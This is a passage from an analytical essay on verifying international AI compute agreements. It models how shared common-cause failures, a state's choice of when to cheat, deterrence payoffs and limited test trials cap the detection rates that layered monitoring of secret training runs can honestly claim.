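If the same three hardware layers are checked every month for a year, and their separate misses are independent from month to month, the chance of detection over the year depends on how long the common cause lasts.

If the common cause is also redrawn independently each month, the three layers jointly miss 0.587 percent of violations in any one round, about 0.003 percent after two rounds, and less than one in a trillion trillion after twelve. If the common cause persists all year, the same 0.5 percent of violations escape every round. Repeated checks can then catch violations that were missed because the layers happened to fail independently at the same time, but they can't lower the miss rate below 0.5 percent.

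Many real causes would last until someone found and fixed them. Suppose the verifier has a 5 percent chance each month of discovering the common cause and repairing it before that month's check. The chance that the cause survives all twelve months is 0.95¹², or 54 percent, so the joint miss rate is

0.005 × 0.95¹² = 0.0027

or about 0.27 percent.

| Chance of repair each month | Joint miss rate after twelve rounds |
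|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50% |
| 1% | 0.44% |
| 5% | 0.27% |
| 10% | 0.14% |
| 20% | 0.03% |

The verifier would need a monthly repair rate of about 17.5 percent to cut the floor tenfold within a year. Spending on counterintelligence or audits of the analysis system could therefore lower the floor more than spending on extra rounds.

The length of the violation also limits the number of useful rounds. A three-month run allows time for only three monthly checks, and a 5 percent chance of repair each month lowers the floor only to 0.43 percent. Evidence that outlasts the run can help, because a verifier that keeps its old power records and chip certificates can recheck them after fixing a fault in the analysis system.

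Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, members update their chip registers at least every 90 days, declared sites accept continuous monitoring of chip use, and each member can face at most 20 challenge inspections a year. A monthly challenge inspection at one suspected site would use up 12 of the 20. Continuous monitoring has no such limit, but it isn't a series of independent checks, because any blind spot a camera has stays the same all year.

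Brief outages come closest to being independent from one round of checks to the next. A storm might cut the power to the verifier's sensors and ground its inspectors, or a software fault might stop the analysis system for a day, but the layers would be working again by the next month. Rounds still need to be far enough apart, because even an environmental cause can linger. The NRC lists eight common-cause failures of water strainers at two reactors at one nuclear site over eight days in July 2006, and counts them all as one event. Daily checks that week would have kept running into the same problem.

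A mole or a bribed analyst stays in place until the verifier catches them, and a software flaw remains until someone patches it. The 5 percent repair rate describes these causes, although the true rate could be much higher or lower. Finding a software flaw may not be enough to fix it, because, as Scher and colleagues point out, the owners of AI chips could choose not to update the chips' built-in software.

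Some causes persist for years. A flaw in a chip's physical design remains until the owner replaces the chip, and an exemption for military sites remains until the parties renegotiate it. An undeclared site stays off the verifier's list however many times inspectors visit the declared ones. While a cause like these persists, later checks are no more likely to succeed than the first.

If the common-cause rate of 0.5 percent combines short-lived and lasting causes, repeated checks remove only the short-lived part. For example, if half of the rate comes from brief outages and half from a flaw in the chips, the joint miss rate after a year of repeated checks is about 0.25 percent.

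A verifier can also shorten the time a common cause goes unnoticed by staggering the audits of its own layers. Suppose it audits each of the three layers once a quarter, and any one audit would reveal the cause. If all three audits happen on the same day, a cause that arises at a random time goes unnoticed for an average of about six weeks. If the verifier instead audits one layer each month in rotation, the average falls to about two weeks with the same number of audits. Staggering helps only if an audit can reveal the cause; a routine test of a power meter, for example, would not expose a mole, however often the verifier repeated it.

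## Does the ceiling hold against a state that chooses when to cheat?

The calculations so far have treated the common cause and the decision to cheat as unrelated, as if a state started its secret runs on random dates and sometimes happened to have a mole in place. A real state would know whether it had a mole and could wait until it did before starting a run. The layers would then miss a much larger share of violations.

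### Pumps do not wait for a good moment

A failure rate based on accidental failures, like the β values from nuclear plants, gives the chance that equipment is not working at a moment unrelated to the fault. A state's chance of deceiving the verifier also depends on what the state knows when it decides to act.

*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives an example in which an attacker can carry out one of two plans. Everyone agrees that plan A has a 30 percent chance of success and plan B a 60 percent chance. An attacker with no further information always picks B and succeeds 60 times in 100. If the attacker can find out beforehand whether each plan would work, it does nothing in the 28 cases out of 100 where both would fail, and in the other 72 it picks a plan that works. Every attack that happens then succeeds, even though the defender's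 estimates of 30 and 60 percent were correct.

Patience has a similar effect. If an attacker strikes only on days when its chance of success is above some threshold, raising the threshold makes it wait longer but succeed more often. Brown and Cox conclude that the probability of success "given an attack" is undefined until the analyst says how the attacker decides. The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* (2008) similarly criticises a US government model for treating terrorists' decisions as random events rather than as choices by people who can see the defences.

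A state can also choose how to cheat, and Baker and colleagues note that a rational prover would pick the kind of violation the verifier is least likely to catch. If runs at undeclared sites are the hardest to catch, every violator will use such a site. In the earlier example where the other layers found half of these runs, the ceiling would then fall from 98.5 to 50 percent, however closely the verifier watched the declared sites.

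### The case for adding layers anyway

Cankaya is more optimistic about layers in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper for MIRI. He proposes devices that record evidence of what the chips in a data centre are doing, so that the verifier can later check random samples. Cankaya thinks such a system doesn't need perfect security everywhere, even against a rival with some of the world's best hackers, because a state that secretly breaks a treaty wants to stay hidden. It fails if the verifier exposes it even once, whereas an openly hostile state can attack as often as it likes. The verifier can therefore add layers until cheating is no longer worth the risk.

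The model of a state that chooses when to cheat comes from cryptography. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) studies parties who want to compute something together without revealing their private data to each other. Cryptographers had usually assumed either that everyone follows the rules or that a cheat will break any rule, even if it gets caught. A *covert adversary* will also break any rule, but it would rather not get caught. Aumann and Lindell guarantee that the honest parties will detect an attempt to cheat with at least a certain probability, called the *deterrence factor*. A deterrence factor of one half can be enough to deter some cheats, and it takes much less computation than perfect security.

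The factor applies to each cheat. Aumann and Lindell explain why with an adversary that plays honestly 99 percent of the time. The other parties could catch it cheating in at most 1 percent of all games, so a fair test has to measure detection as a share of its cheats.

The guarantee also has to hold for every strategy, including waiting for the best moment, so it is much stronger than an average detection rate. If a treaty's layers catch 99.5 percent of violations that begin at random times, but a state can tell when a violation would fall in the other 0.5 percent, the treaty's deterrence factor is zero.

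Cankaya concedes that a prover could rehearse in secret on a copy of the verification system and use only the methods that had proved reliable. But he replies that the prover would still have to get past every layer at once, on every attempt.

Repeated cheating makes detection much more likely if each attempt carries an independent risk. For example, if a secret run consists of 500 computing jobs and each has an independent 1 percent chance of exposing it, the verifier has a 99.3 percent chance of catching the run. But a method that reliably hides one job will probably hide the other 499 for the same reason, and a state that rehearses its methods will select the reliable ones.

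### A prover that picks its moment

A small model shows how much this matters. (All its figures are illustrative.) Suppose that on 0.5 percent of occasions the prover has a way to defeat every layer. It knows this, and it cheats. On all other occasions it has no such method, but it gambles and cheats anyway with probability *a*. Four independent layers are then watching, each of which detects 90 percent of violations, so together they miss 1 gamble in 10,000. The share of violations that the verifier detects is

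detection = 0.995*a* × 0.9999 / (0.005 + 0.995*a*)

In an example with 100,000 occasions to cheat and *a* set to 0.1, the prover has a sure method on 500 occasions and cheats undetected on all of them. It also risks cheating on 9,950 of the other 99,500, and the layers miss one of those violations. In total, 501 of the 10,450 violations escape, so the verifier detects 95.2 percent.

| Chance of cheating without a sure method (*a*) | Violations per 100,000 occasions | Undetected violations | Share of violations detected |
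|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 510 | 99.5% |
| 0.1 | 10,450 | 501 | 95.2% |
| 0.01 | 1,495 | 500 | 66.5% |
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 0% |

The first row is the case from earlier sections, in which the state cheats whether or not a common cause protects it. In the last row, it cheats only when it is certain to escape detection. Layer quality and the frequency of the common cause are the same in every row.

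The formula for the ceiling, 1 − *c*, is still correct, because *c* is a share of *violations*. As the gambles disappear, *c* rises from 0.5 percent to 4.8, then 33.4 and finally 100 percent. Estimating *c* from how often the common cause is present would be a mistake. That frequency stays at 0.5 percent, which would give a ceiling of 99.5 percent when the true ceiling can be far lower.

As before, more layers barely help, and better deterrence lowers the detection rate. If harsher penalties cut *a* from 0.1 to 0.01, the number of violations falls by six-sevenths, but the share detected drops from 95.2 to 66.5 percent, because the penalties discourage only the violations the verifier would have caught.

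The number of undetected violations stays between 500 and 510 per 100,000 occasions, so a government can put the chance that a rival will cheat and get away with it at about 0.5 percent without knowing *a*. If it already suspects that a run is under way and wants to know whether the layers would have detected it, it needs the detection rate per violation. That rate depends on *a*, which nobody outside the rival's government is likely to know.

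The 0.5 percent applies to a single occasion, but a patient state may get many. If each year brings an independent 0.5 percent chance of an opening, the chance of at least one in ten years is 4.9 percent. Short-lived common causes therefore give a patient state more openings, even though they seemed harmless when the verifier could check again the next month. The state can use an opening only if it recognises it in time and the opening lasts as long as the evidence would otherwise be visible. A permanent flaw is either there or not, so waiting doesn't make it more likely.

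Besides waiting, a state can invest in finding a way past the layers, which could push the 0.5 percent up. The threat model in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* includes states that spend billions of dollars on subverting verification, because the benefits of a violation may look very large.

### How large a gain can detection deter?

A state deciding whether to cheat would compare its possible gain with its possible loss. Let *D* be the probability that the verifier detects the violation, *G* the gain from cheating and *P* the penalty for getting caught, with *G* and *P* measured relative to complying.

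If the state keeps its gain *G* whether or not the verifier catches it, cheating is worth *G* − *DP*, where *D* is the probability of detection and *P* is the penalty. The threat of the penalty deters cheating when *DP* is greater than *G*. The common cause lowers detection from 99.99 to 99.5 percent, which reduces the largest gain the threat can deter only slightly, from 0.9999 to 0.995 times the penalty.

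If the state gains only when it escapes, the condition is (1 − *D*)*G* < *DP*, or

*G* / *P* < *D* / (1 − *D*)

The common cause now seems to matter a great deal. At 99.99 percent detection, the threat of a penalty deters cheating for any gain up to 9,999 times the penalty. That limit falls to 199 times at 99.5 percent detection and 32 times at 97 percent.

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same condition for arms control, writing it as a requirement that the miss rate be below 1/(1 + *G*/*P*). (He calls the miss rate β, but it is unrelated to the beta factor.) Aumann and Lindell define a version of each case. Under their weaker definition, a cheat obtains the other parties' secrets even if they detect the cheating, which Aumann and Lindell compare to letting a bank robber keep the stolen money. Under the stronger definition, a cheat who is detected gets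 nothing.

The drop from 9,999 to 199 matters only for states whose gain from cheating is between 199 and 9,999 times the penalty. Detection at 99.5 percent is enough to deter states below that range, and even 99.99 percent does not deter states above it. Nobody knows where a real state would fall. Koopmanschap and Barten say their analysis ends at detection and does not specify what response would deter violations, so the penalty is also an open question.

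A state that can choose when to cheat is a more serious problem. The 99.5 percent figure applies only to a state that can't tell whether a common cause is protecting it. If the state knows it has no protection, it faces 99.99 percent detection, so the penalty still deters it unless the gain from cheating is more than 9,999 times the penalty. But no penalty will deter a state that knows its method is sure to escape detection, because it faces no risk.

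Deterrence also depends on what happens after an alarm. Cankaya points out that a mismatch in the evidence might come from cheating, a random hardware fault or an error in the verifier's software, and that a state which expects to pass off a violation as a malfunction has less to fear. If it can explain away one finding in ten and keep its gain, the effective detection rate falls from 99.5 to 89.6 percent, and the largest gain for which the threat of punishment still deters cheating falls from 199 to 8.6 times the penalty. The verifier can't solve this by punishing every anomaly, because a compliant state would be punished for false alarms too and have less reason to comply. Cankaya proposes testing the system for typical false alarms and agreeing in advance on an investigation that ends in a finding of either error or malice.

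### Would a state that gets caught keep its advantage?

An advantage in AI resembles both cases. Once a training run is finished, the state has a model it can copy and hide, and its engineers know how to build another. A penalty doesn't take that away. But much of the value may lie in being ahead, and rivals who discover the run can resume their own work.

In a mixed case, a state that gets caught keeps a share *k* of its gain, and the limit becomes *D* / (1 − *D*(1 − *k*)).

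| Detection probability | Keeps nothing | Keeps 1% | Keeps 10% | Keeps everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 9,999 | 99 | 10.0 | 1.00 |
| 99.5% | 199 | 67 | 9.5 | 0.995 |
| 97% | 32 | 24 | 7.6 | 0.97 |

(The entries give the largest gain that the threat can deter, as a multiple of the penalty.)

If the state keeps even a tenth of its gain after being caught, the limit at 99.99 percent detection falls from 9,999 to 10, and the common cause hardly matters. The very large ratios require the response to remove almost all of the gain, which seems unlikely once a run is complete. For AI, stopping a run early or increasing the penalty would therefore probably deter cheating more than raising detection from 99.5 to 99.99 percent.

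*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers a case where timely detection does remove the advantage of cheating. Two rival powers agree to pause AI development. If one secretly advances and the other finds out in time, both go back to racing. If the other doesn't find out, the cheater pulls ahead. In Gan's example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country before the cost of monitoring, undetected cheating is worth 3.2 to the cheater, and an open race is worth 1.0. A cheater therefore stands to gain 0.7 or lose 1.5, so a detection probability of about 32 percent is enough to deter it. Lowering the ceiling from 99.99 to 97 percent would make no difference to deterrence in this case.

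Gan chose these payoffs for illustration, so the 32 percent is not an estimate. But with Gan's other inputs unchanged, the detection probability needed to deter cheating never goes above 70 percent, however valuable control over advanced AI is. When that control is worth more, a state also has more to lose from returning to a race, because a race carries a higher risk of a catastrophe in which that value is lost. The result depends much more on both countries believing that a race is dangerous. A state that thought racing no riskier than pausing would expect to lose only some development costs if it got caught, and a high enough value of control could then make cheating worthwhile at any detection probability below 100 percent.

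Deterring a breakout is also different from stopping one. At 32 percent detection, a state that tried anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. A government worried about a reckless or misinformed rival would want a much higher detection rate, so the ceiling matters again.

The alarm also has to come in time. At the start of the agreement in Gan's model, the country that is behind needs 12 months to catch up with a paused leader. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so after two years that country needs only 5.7 months. Monitoring that would expose 32 percent of breakouts within 12 months would expose about 17 percent within 5.7 months. *Timely inspection and deterrence* uses the term *critical time* for the longest delay before detection that still meets an agreement's objectives. An alarm after that point should count as a miss, so a layer's miss rate can rise over the life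 of a treaty even if the layer doesn't change.

Verification can also reduce the gain from cheating. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that an agreement's stability depends on how much defecting first improves a state's chance of winning the race, and that good verification would make it harder to build a large lead. Cankaya aims for a system in which any evasion is either very likely to be caught or too small to matter. If a state has to keep its run small to hide it, verification limits the gain even when the layers fail to detect the run.

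### A prover that might be wrong

So far, we have assumed that a prover with a sure way to evade detection knows that it works. In practice, the prover could only believe this, and being wrong would have serious consequences. This is the strongest objection to the selection model, and we can test it by changing the model.

Suppose the prover is wrong half the time. Out of 100,000 occasions, it now believes on 1,000 that it can defeat every layer. On 500 of those it is right. On the other 500 the four layers work normally and catch it almost every time. If it acts on its belief each time, the detection rates are:

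| Chance of cheating without a supposed method (*a*) | Prover always right | Prover wrong half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| 0.1 | 95.2% | 95.4% |
| 0.01 | 66.5% | 74.9% |
| 0 | 0% | 50.0% |

Detection improves most where it was lowest, but 50 percent is still far below the supposed ceiling of 99.5 percent. The prover's mistakes only add violations that the verifier catches, so about 500 violations per 100,000 occasions still go undetected.

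The larger benefit would come from deterring a prover that doubts its evasion methods. If it knows that they fail half the time, it faces a detection probability of about 50 percent. If it gains only from undetected violations, it will cheat when the gain exceeds the penalty and hold back when the penalty is larger. In the second case, all 500 undetected violations disappear, which no number of extra layers with the same weakness could achieve.

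How much doubt it takes to deter the prover depends on the stakes. If the gain is ten times the penalty, the prover will cheat unless it thinks its method is at least 91 percent likely to fail. If the penalty is ten times the gain, it will cheat only if it is at least 91 percent sure of success. The reply therefore works well when the gain is modest and the penalty severe, but is much weaker for a state that expects a decisive advantage.

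Rehearsing on a secret copy of the verification system reduces the prover's doubt, but it has a limit much like the verifier's, because the copy includes only what the prover knows about. If there is a 5 percent chance that the real system contains something else that would expose the run, no number of successful rehearsals can raise the prover's confidence above 95 percent. The prover would also still have some doubt after the run, because under Cankaya's design it has to store its records and the verifier can later demand a random sample of them.

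A remaining doubt of 5 percent is a weak deterrent by itself, because a prover that gains only from an undetected violation will hold back only if the penalty is at least 19 times the gain. A verifier could increase the doubt by keeping one layer secret or changing the layers unpredictably, but both are hard to reconcile with a treaty whose parties must agree on how they will be inspected. National intelligence is an exception, because states keep their sources secret from rivals.

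## What can a verification regime honestly claim?

In most years a verifier will have nothing to report. The certificates match the declarations, the power records look ordinary, the inspectors find nothing and no whistleblower comes forward. Either the state is complying or every layer has missed the same violation. The lower the joint miss rate, the more a lack of findings should reassure other governments, so the common-cause floor on that rate also limits the reassurance.

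### What silence is worth

Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a rival is carrying out a secret run, and then no layer raises an alarm. If we ignore false alarms for now, a million cases with that 10 percent chance would include 100,000 with a violation and 900,000 without. If the joint miss rate is 0.5 percent, 500 of the violations go undetected. The verifier then gets no alarm in 900,500 cases, and about 1 in 1,800 of those is a violation.

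| Joint miss rate | Violations that escape, out of 100,000 | Chance of a violation after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10 | 1 in 90,000 |
| 0.5% | 500 | 1 in 1,800 |
| 3% | 3,000 | 1 in 300 |

(The 10 percent starting point and all the miss rates in this section are illustrative.)

The general rule is simplest in terms of odds. A 10 percent chance is odds of 1 to 9, and

odds of a violation after silence = joint miss rate × odds before

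The joint miss rate cannot fall below the common-cause fraction *c*, so the absence of alarms can reduce the odds of a violation by a factor of at most 1/*c*. That factor is 200 if *c* is 0.5 percent and 33 if *c* is 3 percent. The product rule, which treats the layers as independent, would give a factor of 100,000 for five layers that each detect 90 percent of violations.

What a government believed beforehand affects the final probability but not the limit on the factor. With *c* at 0.5 percent, a government that starts at 50 percent can get down to 1 in 201 at best, while one that starts at 1 percent can reach about 1 in 20,000. The second figure is lower only because that government trusted the rival more to begin with. A verifier that reports to several governments should therefore publish the factor and let each government apply it to its own starting probability.

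False alarms make silence less common. But if they are equally likely whether or not the state is cheating, they remove the same share of silent cases from both groups, so they don't change how strongly silence suggests compliance.

A long clean record has the same limit if the common cause lasts. Suppose a verifier is looking for a single hidden site that would have been in use since the treaty began, using five layers that each have a 90 percent chance of detection, with a β of 5 percent. If the chance of a violation starts at 10 percent, one year without a detection lowers it to 1 in 1,797. Ten such years lower it only to 1 in 1,801, because further rounds cannot find a site that the common cause keeps hidden.

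A clean record also doesn't show that the layers work, because even useless layers will have one if nobody has cheated. Before 1991, inspectors in Iraq had years of reassuring results from declared sites.

The miss rate in the rule must also be a share of *violations*. In the earlier example of a state that rarely cheats unless it has a sure method, about a third of its violations go undetected. Finding nothing then lowers the odds of a violation only by a factor of about three.

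### Working backwards from a target

A government might start with the detection rate it wants and ask how small the shared part has to be. For layers that each miss 10 percent of violations, the largest β that still meets the target is:

| Target detection rate | Three layers | Four layers | Five layers | Any number of layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.2% | 9.9% | 10% | 10% |
| 99.9% | 0 | 0.90% | 0.99% | 1% |
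| 99.99% | out of reach | 0 | 0.09% | 0.1% |
| 99.999% | out of reach | out of reach | 0 | 0.01% |

With five layers, a detection target of 99.9 percent requires a β of about 1 percent or less, which is at the bottom of the range engineers use for well-designed equipment. A target of 99.99 percent requires a β of about 0.09 percent or less, so no more than about one in 1,100 of a layer's misses can have a common cause. Four layers reach 99.99 percent only if they share no cause at all, because the product of their miss rates already equals the 0.01 percent allowed.

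The last column gives the limit for an unlimited number of layers. Going from five layers to infinitely many raises the allowable β for 99.99 percent detection only from 0.09 to 0.1 percent, whereas 99 percent detection is possible with three layers and a β of 9 percent. The lower target can be met even if the estimate of β is fairly inaccurate, but the higher ones require someone to demonstrate that β is small enough.

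### How many trials would it take?

The direct way to demonstrate a low joint miss rate is to stage violations and count how many escape every layer. If none escapes in *N* trials, the true rate could still be above zero. The usual upper limit is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5 percent chance of happening:

(1 − *m*)ᴺ = 0.05, which gives *m* ≈ 3/*N*

Showing with 95 percent confidence that the joint miss rate *m* is below 0.5 percent takes about 600 trials without a joint miss, and showing that it is below 0.01 percent takes about 30,000. If one trial ends in a joint miss, the 0.5 percent claim requires about 950 trials in total.

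At one mock violation a week, 600 trials would take eleven and a half years and 30,000 would take 577. A verifier could run many trials at once, and could test power meters or chip certificates thousands of times by computer. But measuring a joint miss rate requires testing all the layers on the same violation, including whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, and nobody can simulate those as easily.

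Measuring β directly is no quicker and gives the same result. In 600 trials, a layer that misses 10 percent would miss about 60. If another layer catches all 60, the upper limit on β is 3/60, or 5 percent.

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) uses this arithmetic for the software that protects reactors. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for its inspectors, says that showing a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 46,000 tests without a failure for 99 percent confidence, and about 7,000 for 50 percent. A claimed miss rate therefore needs a stated confidence level. After 600 trials without a miss, a verifier could correctly report a joint miss rate below 0.5 percent at 95 percent confidence, or below 0.12 percent at 50 percent confidence.

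ONR also says the tests should be a random selection of the situations the system will meet, in proportion to how often each occurs, and that no test should affect the result of another. A treaty exercise would have trouble meeting either condition.

Nobody knows how often a cheating state would use each method of evasion. A red team would mostly try methods that the verifier's experts already know about and the layers' designers have prepared for, so the exercise would contain too many of the violations that the layers were built to catch. Rival states could help design the trials, but each would have a reason to keep its best method to itself. An exercise without a mole also cannot measure what a mole would do, as in the earlier example of tests at a friendly data centre.

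Suppose a red team tries ten methods 60 times each and never gets past every layer. If a method that fails once will nearly always fail, the 600 trials provide little more information than ten would. With ten trials, the upper limit on the evasion rate is about 26 percent, and that limit holds only if the ten methods are a fair sample of what states would try.

Exercises are still useful, because a single joint miss could reveal a common cause nobody had thought of, which may be worth more than hundreds of successes. But a clean result supports a claim about the tactics used in the exercise, and extending it to other tactics is a matter of judgement.

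### What a nuclear regulator will accept

Nuclear operators have the same difficulty, since they cannot wait for thousands of real emergencies to prove that their safety systems work. ONR therefore limits what operators may claim.

According to ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014), a claim about common-cause failure should generally be no better than one failure per 100,000 demands (occasions when the system has to work). ONR judged this to be the best figure that current data and methods could support for a simple system. The limit may need to be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000, depending on how complex or novel the system is and on the nature of the threat. An operator with exceptionally good data could argue for a better figure.

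The product rule also gives a joint miss rate of one in 100,000 for five 90-percent layers. A verifier that claimed 99.999 percent detection would be claiming about the best performance that ONR would normally accept from simple equipment, but for an untried and complicated system facing a hostile state. If the verifier used the 1-in-1,000 figure instead, it could claim at most 99.9 percent.

The limits for software are stricter. ONR considers 1 in 10,000 the best justifiable claim for any single computer-based safety system. Without a sufficiently robust justification, an operator should not claim a failure probability much better than 3 in 10. ONR also warns inspectors about operators who combine several weak systems and claim a little credit for each. The total credit can become inappropriately large, and it is hard to tell whether the software in these systems would fail together. ONR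 therefore limits the combined claim for such systems to a failure probability of about 1 in 10. If the operator wants more credit, inspectors should consider holding each system to the stricter standard for safety systems. The case for a treaty that relies on many mediocre layers is much the same kind of argument.

These limits show how a regulator with decades of operating experience treats very small numbers that nobody can test. They don't provide a value of *c* for a treaty, because they rest on judgement and apply to claims about accidental and design failures at nuclear sites. The true *c* could be well above 1 in 1,000, particularly if undeclared sites are hard to find.

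ONR may also drop the numerical limit. Its draft revision of *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, released for consultation in July (ONR, 2026), has no such figure in its principle on common causes. The draft keeps the reasoning that the possibility of a common-cause failure limits overall reliability, however many redundant channels there are. ONR plans to publish the final version by the end of 2026.

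When reliability data are unavailable, the 2014 principles call for a thorough examination of the technical issues, a review of precedents, regular updates and, for complex systems, an independent third-party assessment. A treaty verifier could do all of these long before running 600 trials.

### How much certainty is enough?

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) points out that no agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable. The 1987 INF Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, which banned a class of missiles, achieved rather high certainty, but this took years of negotiation and a narrow focus on one kind of activity. The paper treats the level of certainty as a choice for political leaders, who have to weigh it against cost, delay and the security risks of letting inspectors in.

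They illustrate the choice with a perfect monitoring system that covers 80 percent of a state's computing hardware. Whether the uncovered 20 percent matters depends on why the parties wanted the agreement. The floor *c* would be 20 percent if violations were spread evenly over the hardware and no other layer watched the other 20 percent. It would be close to 100 percent if a cheating state used only the hardware that nobody monitored.

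Harack and colleagues also multiply the miss rates of different mechanisms, a step most proposals leave out. If a state has a 20 percent chance of getting past one mechanism and a 5 percent chance of getting past another, it has a 1 percent chance of getting past both, provided the two are fully independent. The example holds up fairly well without full independence. If common causes account for 5 percent of the smaller miss rate (β = 0.05), the result rises from 1 to 1.2 percent. At worst it would be 5 percent, the smaller of the two miss rates. With a β like that, a modest claim based on two imperfect mechanisms needs only a small correction, while a five-layer claim of 99.999 percent detection needs a large one.

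The opposite danger is that opponents of a treaty will treat any remaining doubt as a reason to reject it. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) describes how this happened with nuclear testing. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, not seismological findings. The talks failed, and the treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

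One of the arguments was about a real method of evasion, in which a state muffles a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a ban assumed this would be easy and said any chance of it was reason enough to reject one. Supporters stressed how hard it would be and what would happen to a state that got caught. Daley expects the same dispute over AI, and expects some demands to be "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements".

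Nobody can prove that *c* is zero, so a standard that requires it would rule out every agreement, including those that most governments now regard as successes. Critics could therefore easily use the common-cause floor to oppose any agreement. An objection is more useful if it names a cause, estimates roughly how often that cause would hide a violation, and says what would fix it. For example, the objection that the same contractor supplies three of the five layers meets that test.

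Daley also explains that a higher standard of assurance usually requires more access, which reveals more of a state's secrets. The state responds by restricting what it shares, and the resulting uncertainty leads to demands for still more access. The floor is another reason for restraint, because adding an intrusive layer with the same weakness would expose more secrets without reducing *c*.

The floor is a strong argument against claiming 99.999 percent detection, but it does not show that 99 percent is inadequate. Whether 99 percent is enough depends on what a single undetected run could do, what the alternative to the treaty is, and how easily a state could be deterred. If one secret run could give a state a lasting and decisive advantage, even a 1 percent chance of missing it might be too high. That objection would be serious, but it is about the stakes and would apply even if all the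 layers were independent.

### A claim that others can check

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that its methods together make it "highly unlikely" that an illicit training run split across many small sites could stay secret. That may well be true, but a reader can't tell whether it means a 90 percent chance of detection or 99.99 percent, or whether it allows for one weakness that would defeat several methods.

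A better claim would start by stating the size of violation it covers, because a detection rate for large sites is little guide to the rate for small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten define an *enforcement breaking point* as the threshold at which a method stops being effective. For satellite surveillance, they put it at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, below which the method might fail.

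The claim should also count only the layers that could catch the run in question. Harack and colleagues, for example, assume that whistleblower programmes can help in relatively open settings such as academic research but not with militaries or secret government projects, so a cautious verifier would leave that layer out for a run at a military site. Baker and colleagues note that a rational state would choose the route with the lowest detection rate, so the headline figure should be the rate for that route rather than an average.

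To estimate the common-cause fraction *c* for undeclared sites, a verifier could start from how many chips can already be traced. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research organisation, has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has traced only 15 percent to specific facilities. Hundreds of thousands of chips, and possibly millions, have no known owner. Epoch AI was looking for large facilities in public sources, so a treaty body with declarations and inspectors should do much better. Still, a verifier that assumed a very low *c* would have to explain where the unaccounted-for chips were.

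Daley recommends that the parties agree on threat models in advance, disclose who funds the tests, have others repeat the tests, and publish confidence intervals. A panel that both sides trust could keep the methods of evasion secret and release only its conclusions and the range of uncertainty.

With invented numbers, the resulting claim might read:

> This estimate covers secret training runs that last at least three months at a single site with more than 10,000 H100s. When no common cause is at work, we expect each of our five layers to miss 10 to 20 percent of such runs, independently of the others. We also assume that a common cause blinds all five layers in 0.5 to 3 percent of cases, a range that rests on judgement. The causes we considered are a leak of our plans, a flaw in parts from a shared supplier, an error in our analysis system, and an undeclared site that no layer finds. On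 these assumptions, the five layers together would detect between 97.0 and 99.5 percent of such runs. In 300 joint exercises, no mock run escaped every layer, so we have 95 percent confidence that the joint miss rate is below about 1 percent for tactics like those we tried. The estimate does not apply to smaller sites or to a state that can tell when our layers are blind.

The detection rate depends much more on *c* than on the layers' ordinary miss rates, so a reader who disagrees with the claim can focus on *c*. Raising every layer's ordinary miss rate from 10 to 20 percent lowers the detection rate by only about 0.03 percentage points, while raising *c* from 0.5 to 3 percent lowers it by 2.5 points. A government that finds 97 percent too low should therefore ask first about the four causes on the list and any missing from it.
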